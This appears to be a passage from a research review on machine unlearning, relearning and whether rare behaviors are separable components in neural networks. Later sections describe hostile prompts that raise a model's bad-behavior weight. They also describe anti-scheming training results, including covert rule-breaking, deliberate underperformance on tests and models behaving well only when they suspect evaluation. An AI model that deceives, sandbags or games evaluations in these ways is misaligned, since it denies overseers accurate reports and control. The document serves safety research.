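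The effect of connections among forgotten facts depends on the unlearning method. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, models recalled well-connected facts least after gradient ascent but most after training to give generic answers in place of the real ones. To test whether the connections caused this difference, the researchers rewrote questions to mention more of the connected people and places. This raised recall from 11% to 69% after generic-answer training but lowered it from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent.

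The rewritten questions also contained more clues, which could explain the rise, though not the fall. Generic answers seem to leave the links between facts intact, so mentioning one fact can still lead the model to recall another. But this experiment measured recall from prompts, not relearning, so it doesn't show which facts would return under further training.

### Recovery through similar wording

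A model may also regain unlearned facts after training on new text that contains none of them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that similar wording matters more than a shared topic in reviving these facts.

The researchers made the model unlearn ten TOFU authors and then checked whether it could give their full names when asked questions such as "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City?" They retrained it on one of two sets of questions. The topical set asked for other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other set used the same wording as the test questions but asked for the full names of different authors, whom the model was meant to remember. It shared no names with the test questions.

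The set with similar wording restored more names than the topical set with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the similarly worded set restored names within a few steps, while the topical set restored none, even though its questions and answers contained the names the model had to produce. Like the data in the retraining test, the similarly worded set did not contain the answers, so they must have come from the model's weights.

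In the BLUR benchmark, training on closely related text revived the most knowledge, but the sets of text differed in size, so the model trained for more steps on some than on others. When researchers gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best result along the way, the advantage of related text largely disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about the books.

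The names returned because gradient ascent had raised the loss much more on the phrase introducing them than on the names themselves. The forget set included other questions about the ten authors, but the answers to the full-name questions all followed nearly the same pattern, with a phrase such as "The full name of the author" and then a different name. The phrase corresponds to *g* in the calculation above, because each of these answers contributes to its gradient. Retraining on other authors restored the phrase, and the names came back with it.

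To prevent this, the researchers had a language model rewrite the full-name questions in many ways before unlearning. With no common phrase to suppress, gradient ascent lowered the probability of the names and the surrounding words about equally. After 50 steps of unlearning, no names returned during retraining. The model also kept more of the knowledge it was meant to keep, as its average score on the retain set rose from 0.16 to 0.31.

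Here entanglement with retained knowledge did allow the forgotten knowledge to return, because the forgotten and retained answers used the same phrase. This was possible only because the unlearning had suppressed the phrase instead of the names. Similarly, a logical clause recovered when Kodama and colleagues trained only on other clauses.

### Slow recovery can also mean damage

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) compared unlearned networks with networks retrained without the target data. They used image classifiers, which can be retrained several times with little compute. After removing one class from ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned each network on five images of that class until it recognized at least 90% of the class's test images.

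The table gives their results for ten retrained networks and four unlearning methods.

| Network | Runs that relearned the class | Epochs needed | Accuracy on the other classes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | – |

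SSD and POUR-D relearned the class sooner than the retrained networks did and kept more of their accuracy on the others, so they had a real head start. SCRUB's recovery is misleading because its accuracy on the other classes was 0%, which suggests that it assigned all or nearly all images to the forgotten class. A network that assigned every image to that class would recognize 100% of it without being able to distinguish it from the others.

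Amnesiac never relearned the class, but its internal activations differed from those of a network that had never seen it. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, networks retrained without the class scored 0.80 with one another on images of that class, while Amnesiac scored only 0.09 with them. Its accuracy on the other classes was still 98% before the relearning test. Resistance to relearning therefore doesn't prove that a network has returned to the state it would have had without the data.

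A language model can resist relearning simply because unlearning has damaged it overall. Ataee and Triantafillou show that some unlearning changes a model broadly. They measured how sensitive the loss on different texts was to each weight, before and after unlearning. They call a change globally destructive when sensitivity on general text changes at least three quarters as much as on the target or related text. A model changed this way might fail the retraining test because it has trouble learning or answering anything.

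A developer could check for general damage by teaching the unlearned model some harmless new facts. If the model learns them at the normal speed but the unlearned facts do not return, general damage is an unlikely explanation. This check would suit the deep RMU models that Song and colleagues tested, since none of the models' forgotten answers returned and the comparison gives no score for the models' general usefulness.

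### Copying the outputs into a fresh network

Unlearning methods change the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge, so some of it can always remain. Distillation after unlearning avoids this by training another network to imitate the unlearned model's output probabilities. If that network starts from random weights, it can't learn a fact that never affects those outputs, even if the unlearned model still stores it.

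In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first trained a model without the unwanted data to serve as an ideal example. They then took a model that had the unwanted ability and fine-tuned it to imitate the ideal model's outputs. A little further training brought the ability back. A network that started from random weights and learned to imitate the same outputs acquired the ability much more slowly. The two networks had learned to behave alike, but only the fine-tuned one had started with the ability in its weights.

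This extends what Kodama and colleagues saw in their small logical networks, where distilled networks took longest to regain an erased clause.

Distilling a large language model into a fresh network takes computing power on the scale of its original training, so Lee and colleagues developed a version that needs less. They partly randomize the unlearned model's weights with noise, then train this damaged copy to imitate the unlearned model. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but requires more training to repair the rest. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing power. The method needed labels for only 0.01% of the original training data, which is a large advantage when the unwanted material is hard to find.

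Distillation can also lose rare abilities that the developer wants to keep. The new network copies only what the old one does on the text used for distillation. An ability that appears on one token in a million would have very few examples in that text, and losing it would barely change an average score.

### What entanglement does and does not explain

Unlearned knowledge can return even when it is not entangled with knowledge the model has kept. The calculation with *g* includes no retained knowledge, yet nearly everything returns, because suppressing many facts together is the quickest way to lower their scores.

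Entanglement can still make a shallow edit more likely. If the weights that store a fact also serve retained knowledge, changing them raises the loss on the retain set, so training works against the change. A single suppression that acts only on the forgotten subject avoids most of this increase. A developer who picks the setting with the least collateral damage may therefore choose the shallowest edit. The facts later return because the edit left them in place, whether or not the overlap also contributes in other ways.

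Lee and colleagues support this distinction with two networks trained to imitate the same outputs. Both networks had the same abilities to retain, but the knowledge returned quickly only in the one whose weights had previously held it. Exact purification provides similar evidence in image classifiers. It kept backdoors from returning, even though they had started in the same entangled weights as backdoors that did return.

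The evidence from wording is the main exception, because in that case training on retained facts directly undid the suppression. Overlap can let forgotten knowledge return when unlearning has changed something that forgotten and retained answers both use. Varying the wording prevented this without separating the authors' names from anything else the model knew.

The six Wikipedia models of Wybitul and colleagues would allow a more direct test. An experimenter could unlearn biology from each model until the same amount remained accessible inside it, then retrain them all the same way. If biology still returned faster in the more entangled models, the overlap itself would be speeding its return. If the difference disappeared, entanglement would matter mainly because it leads to shallower unlearning.

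## Treating a rare behavior as a separable component

Arguments about removal often describe a model as a mixture of a large good part and a small bad one:

P = (1 − α)P₀ + αP₁

Here P gives the probability of each text the model could write, P₀ is the good part, P₁ is the bad part, and α is the bad part's weight. In this description, removing the behavior means setting α to zero and leaving P₀ unchanged.

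### How prompts change the weight

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) use such a mixture to study adversarial prompts. They score every sentence from −1 to 1 for a behavior such as politeness, and measure a model by the average score of what it writes. To motivate the mixture, they treat the training text as coming from many sources, which they group into better and worse behaved.

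The weight α applies only before the model has read a prompt. After a prompt *s*, the odds that the next sentence comes from P₁ are

α/(1 − α) × P₁(*s*)/P₀(*s*)

Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of a hostile prompt is *e*⁵ (about 148) times as likely under P₁ as under P₀. After three such sentences, the bad part's weight is 77%, and after four it is 99.8%.

The main theorem makes two assumptions. P₁ must stay bad after any prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. Sentences drawn from P₁ must also keep favoring P₁ over P₀, raising the logarithm of the ratio by more than β each on average. Some prompt of

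(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)/β

sentences then brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. With α at one in a million, β = 5 and ε = 0.01, this is about four sentences. Making the behavior a thousand times rarer would add less than one and a half sentences, so in this theory only an α of exactly zero gives full protection.

Wolf and colleagues conjecture that alignment training can even make the bad part easier to reach. They estimated β to be about five times as large in a Llama 2 chat model as in the version without alignment training. If training lowered α from one in a thousand to one in a million but raised β from 1 to 5, log(1/α)/β would fall from 6.9 sentences to 2.8.

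### A split that always exists

Suppose a model answers a question politely 70% of the time, curtly 29% and deceptively 1%. The table shows three ways to split these probabilities into parts, with the answers in each part listed in the same order.

| α | Bad part P₁ | Good part P₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 70.7%, 29.3%, 0% |
| 0.02 | 50%, 0%, 50% | 70.4%, 29.6%, 0% |
| 0.5 | 70%, 28%, 2% | 70%, 30%, 0% |

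All three splits describe the same model exactly, although α varies fiftyfold. Any model that sometimes deceives has such splits, whatever its weights are. A fair die can also be described as a mixture, with probability 5/6 on the numbers one to five and 1/6 on "always six", but no part of the die produces only sixes.

A developer can also sample from P₀ without changing the weights. With the first split, they can check each answer, discard it if it is deceptive, and draw another. The answers that pass follow P₀ exactly, but the network is unchanged and can still produce deceptive answers.

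The theorem makes two assumptions that most splits don't meet. In the last row, for example, 98% of the bad part's answers are harmless. Even a split that met both would describe only the model's outputs. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract the true parts from a model. In their experiments, they replaced P₁ with a copy of the chat model fine-tuned to behave badly. Prompts drawn from this copy made the original chat model behave badly after a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. This supports the theory's account of prompts, but it doesn't locate a bad component in the chat model.

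### Outputs, activations and weights

A behavior is separable in outputs if a filter can tell its outputs from all others. It is separable in activations if some change to the activations while the network runs removes only that behavior. It is separable in weights if deleting some part of the weights has the same effect. A behavior can be separable in one of these ways without the others.

For example, a scanner might recognize insecure code perfectly even if the model writes that code with the same features and weights it uses to repair insecure code. Filtering would then work, but deleting those features and weights would damage the model's ability to repair code.

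The reverse can happen when a model deliberately fails a test. Its wrong answer may be identical to an honest mistake, so no filter on the outputs can tell them apart, but the activations may differ. To test whether the model uses that difference, an experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the behavior changes. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties of the inputs can be read even from randomly initialized networks, and that a trained network may not use a property that a probe can detect.

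A toy model in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) shows that whether a rare feature is separable can differ between activations and weights, and between layers. The network is an autoencoder that represents five rare features in two hidden dimensions, with an extra matrix in the middle that leaves the hidden activations unchanged. The features' directions overlap in the hidden layer, but deleting a feature's column from the first matrix still removes that feature cleanly. The middle matrix, however, has only two parts, and both are active whichever feature is present.

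A behavior can also be separable in activations but not in the next layer's weights. In the example from Olah and colleagues, one weight doubles two opposite features. An experimenter can remove one feature by setting negative activations to zero, but can't remove it alone by changing the weight.

### Splitting the weights into parts

The strongest case for separable components comes from parameter decomposition, which tries to write a network's weights as a sum of parts that can each be switched off on inputs where they aren't needed. Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025, but *AI Engram* (2026) describes their method as very sensitive to its settings and difficult to scale. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* replaced their parts with simpler ones, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a further version to a small language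 model.

This version writes each weight matrix as

*W* = Σ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ + Δ

Component *i* measures how far the incoming activations lie along *v*ᵢ and writes a proportional amount along *u*ᵢ. The remainder Δ contains whatever the components don't capture. A matrix may have more components than rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition.

A second network estimates how important each component is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method multiplies each component by a number between its importance and 1, so a component with importance 1 is unchanged, while one with importance 0 may be weakened by any amount or switched off.

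Training adjusts the components and the importance estimates together. It keeps the output close to the original model's under both random ablations and ablations that an optimizer selects to do as much harm as possible. Other loss terms favor having few important components per token, penalize components that matter on many tokens, and keep Δ small.

The output must stay the same no matter which unimportant components are switched off. Suppose one component raises a word's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Switching off both changes nothing, but switching off either one alone changes the score, so both must count as important. The rule also excludes a decomposition with a separate component for every training example. Such components could reproduce the right output each time without explaining anything about the network, but leaving the unneeded ones on would change the output.

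If the rule held perfectly, a component that mattered only on inputs that trigger a rare behavior would be separable in the weights, meaning that it could be deleted without affecting any other input.

### How well the parts describe a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million weights. They split 24 matrices and ended with about 10,000 components in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. With all components on and Δ removed, the model's prediction loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 originally. With only the important components on, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training.

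The components also don't fully satisfy the rule about ablation. The researchers measured the change in output with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities. When an optimizer took 20 steps to find a harmful set of supposedly unimportant components to ablate, the divergence was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, so some combinations of these components are essential. The researchers argue that perfect robustness may be too strict a demand, because an optimizer can add up tiny interference from many inactive components, but they expect that better decompositions are possible.

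Even a simple behavior involved many components. In one test, the model had to close an angle bracket after a short list. It assigned the right symbol a probability of 0.547, and the researchers found a set of 158 components that could produce this prediction. Removing one of the two most influential components lowered the probability to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then favored other closing symbols. Those two components seem to specify which bracket to close, while others handle closing brackets in general. A developer could remove the specific behavior by deleting only a few of the components, but deleting all 158 would damage many other behaviors.

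Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a component that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon. They changed its output so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, then compared this edit with small LoRA updates trained to do the same. An update trained on ten examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. One trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. The researchers describe the task as cherry-picked, since they chose it because a few components seemed to deal only with emoticons. The edit also redirected a behavior instead of removing it.

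### Removing two memorized completions

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, and a developer who wants to remove one behavior needs only the parts that produce it. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore decompose the weights only for chosen target inputs. For each matrix, a single remainder holds everything else and stays active when the method trains on ordinary text. This training also discourages the target components from interfering with other inputs.

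The researchers applied the method to a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its word embeddings. The targets were two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 components. Some mattered for only one of the lines and others for both, including a few that are active at the start of every line of text.

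Deleting the components specific to one line removed the model's completion of that line, while the KL divergence from the original model on general text stayed below 0.01. The researchers also swapped what two pairs of components write, and the model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". When they ran the decomposition without ordinary text, deleting the resulting components heavily damaged the model's other behavior. The components therefore depend on what else the experimenter asks the method to preserve.

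This is good evidence that a narrow behavior can be nearly separable in weights. However, the two completions are short, fixed associations, which Vigouroux and Sharkey call a relatively easy target. They found 1,638 components in the four-layer model for a broader ability, writing the web-styling language CSS. Many were also active on other text, so they could not simply delete them all. A few were specific to CSS, such as one for indentation in CSS but not in Python, and deleting these affected CSS while sparing other languages.

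The number of components also depends on the target. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the four-layer model for the two Python lines alone, those lines used 77 components. In the decomposition of the whole model, they used 1,708. Parts that always act together on the target can merge into one component, even if they act separately on other text, so the number of components is a poor measure of how many separate parts a behavior has.

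Another problem is that when two mechanisms can produce the same output, the method may keep one and leave the backup in the remainder, where a developer would miss it. Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed this in a toy model they trained to copy a number in two ways. In a preliminary check, they found no sign of a backup mechanism for the Python lines but some for CSS. They did not report retraining the edited models, so it is unknown how quickly the completions would return.

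### Larger models

Shi and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated parameter decomposition only in smaller models than those used with sparse autoencoders. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) extends it to models of up to 8 billion weights, but decomposes only one matrix in each of the larger ones. Its method trains the components to reproduce the matrix's own output, which avoids sending a training signal through all the later layers. It also ties each component to a feature in the activations.

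To test removal, they picked target features from a separately trained sparse autoencoder, deleted the components with the largest estimated effect on those features, and measured how much the target features changed relative to the others. In Qwen-3-8B, this relative change was 6.7 times as large as for random deletions with one target feature and 11.1 times as large with several. For components found with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, it was 0.9 times as large as for random deletions with one target feature and 0.8 times as large with several.

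The edits were much better targeted than random ones, but their scores were only about 0.05, so the target features still changed far less than the others did. Cao and colleagues also measured features, not behaviors, so a deletion that scored well might still leave the behavior in place.

### The case against one module per behavior

One researcher who worked on distillation after unlearning has argued that the search for a separable component may be misguided. Training rewards whatever helps a network predict its data, and the most useful structure usually supports many behaviors. What people call a capability is a consequence of that shared structure, so removing it would mean rebuilding the structure, which takes more work the more has to change. On this view, most unlearning only suppresses a behavior, which explains why a little training brings it back.

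The distillation experiments support the claim about suppression, but they are much weaker evidence against separable components. If a network had a separate module for one behavior, and unlearning only switched off the module's output, a few training steps could switch it on again, so this network would also relearn quickly. Fast relearning shows that something survived unlearning, but not whether it was a module or part of a structure shared with other behaviors.

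Deletion is a better test. If the behavior depends on common structure, removing enough of that structure to slow relearning should damage other abilities. The Python completions are a partial counterexample because removing them did almost no damage, but without a relearning test we don't know how quickly the model would recover them, which matters more. The argument is more convincing for broad abilities such as writing CSS, where most of the components had other uses.

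Selective gradient masking can make knowledge of a subject largely removable by reserving weights for it from the start of training. Networks can therefore store knowledge in separate parts, even if ordinary training does little to encourage this.

### A model that deceives only in rare contexts

Suppose a model is honest except when it handles a company's accounts, has a goal that conflicts with its instructions, and finds no sign of supervision. To deceive someone under those conditions, it has to recognize them, predict what a supervisor will believe, and write a plausible false report. It uses the same abilities to understand accounts, play a negotiator, or explain how a fraud worked, so deleting any of these abilities would also make it worse at those tasks.

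The connection between that situation and the choice to deceive may be specific to the behavior. It could be a small set of weights, like the association between "numpy" and "np", or a general tendency that becomes active in many situations, perhaps one of the persona directions involved in emergent misalignment. A developer could remove such a connection and leave the model fully able to deceive when a user asks for a fictional liar.

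Setting α to zero in the mixture formula would rule out the deceptive reports, but the formula doesn't specify whether the model has lost an ability, a tendency, or the connection between a situation and that tendency.

### What remained after anti-scheming training

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, provides a real case of training against scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. As a proxy for scheming, the researchers measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written principles before acting.

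After training, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 0.4% of the time, down from 13%, across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks. In a separate test, the same training largely stopped models from pursuing a hidden goal that researchers had trained into them, but further adversarial testing still brought out misbehavior.

The remaining 0.4% might come from the original tendency with a smaller weight. In the mixture formula, lowering α multiplies the odds of bad behavior by the same factor after every prompt. If every situation had started at 13%, falling to 0.4% would mean a factor of about 1/37. A situation that started at 50% would then fall to 2.6%, and one that started at 5% would fall to 0.14%. A somewhat more hostile prompt would undo the change. The natural logarithm of 37 is 3.6, so if each hostile sentence added 5 to the log odds, one more would more than cancel the training.

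Training might instead have changed when the model acts covertly. Suppose the model now behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, recognizes 97% of tests, and otherwise acts as before. Its measured rate of covert action would be 3% of 13%, or 0.39%, almost exactly the rate observed after training. In ordinary use, with no test to recognize, the rate would still be 13%.

Some evidence supports this explanation. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers showed experimentally that this awareness reduces covert actions and that its absence increases them, so they could not rule out that it accounts for part of the improvement. But this effect doesn't show how much of the fall from 13% to 0.4% is due to awareness.

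The remaining cases may also have little to do with the original tendency. The model may misread an ambiguous rule, misapply one of its new principles, or do something harmless that the grader counts as covert. In that case, there would be no single remaining component to remove.

An experimenter could begin to distinguish these explanations by comparing the rate in each situation before and after training:

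| Explanation | Change in each situation | When the model doesn't suspect a test | After removing the original mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller weight | Odds fall by a similar factor everywhere | Odds fall by that factor here too | Remaining covert actions stop |
| Different conditions | Most rates fall to zero and a few barely change | Rate stays near its old level | Remaining covert actions stop |
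| Unrelated errors | New rates bear little relation to old ones | No particular pattern | Remaining covert actions continue |

The comparison would need many runs, because at a rate of 0.14%, 10,000 attempts yield only about 14 covert actions. The test of suspicion also needs to include the original model, since both versions may behave worse when they believe nobody is checking. The most useful figure is how much training lowered the rate when neither version suspected a test.

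Even a uniform fall in the odds would not prove that the model contains a component whose weight has fallen. A network could compute one score for acting covertly from all its features, and training could subtract 3.6 from that score. The odds would then fall by the same factor everywhere, even though no part of the network was specific to the behavior. Only an experiment on the activations or weights can distinguish these cases. The researcher would have to find what caused covert actions in the original model, remove it from the trained one, and check the remaining covert actions and the model's other abilities. Parameter decomposition has not been scaled to models of this size, so for now the experiment would have to use directions or sparse autoencoder features.

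### A graded definition of separability

Whether a behavior is a separable component is easier to answer as a matter of degree. An experimenter first fixes a level of removal, such as lowering the behavior to 1% of its original rate on inputs that include the rare contexts where it occurs. Two measurements of the edited model then show how separable the behavior was:

*D* = the largest loss on any ability the developer wants to keep

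*R* = (training steps the edited model needs to relearn the behavior) / (steps a never-learned control needs)

The behavior is more separable the closer *D* is to 0 and *R* is to 1. Both numbers have to come from the same edit, because either is easy to achieve alone:

| Edit | *D* | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the outputs | near 0 | 0, once someone removes the filter |
| Randomize all the weights | very large | 1 or more |
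| Delete a perfectly separable component | 0 | 1 |

Comparing edits at the same level of removal keeps a weak edit from looking better than a strong one. Using the largest loss reveals damage to a single rare ability that an average could obscure. An *R* well above 1 is a warning sign because it may reflect general damage to the model.

This definition applies to any method and doesn't require deciding how many components a behavior has. For the two Python completions, the divergence on general text suggests a very small *D*, while *R* is unknown. For biology in the model trained with selective gradient masking, *R* was about 1, but *D* was substantial because the model also got worse at related subjects.

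The result depends on the best edit tried so far. A large *D* may mean that the behavior is entangled with others or that the method was clumsy, so a better method can show that the behavior is more separable than it seemed. A small *D* also depends on which abilities were tested, because damage to an untested ability would go unnoticed.

*R* would be the harder number to get for a model that deceives only in rare contexts. The control would need the same training without whatever taught the model to deceive, and often nobody knows what that was. A developer could retrain the edited model on deception in a few situations and test it in others, as Deeb and Roger did with facts. But those facts were independent of one another, whereas a tendency can spread from one situation to others, as emergent misalignment shows. The same retraining might therefore also lead a model that had never deceived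 anyone to deceive people in new situations. Without a control, the developer couldn't tell whether the old behavior had returned or the model had learned a new one.
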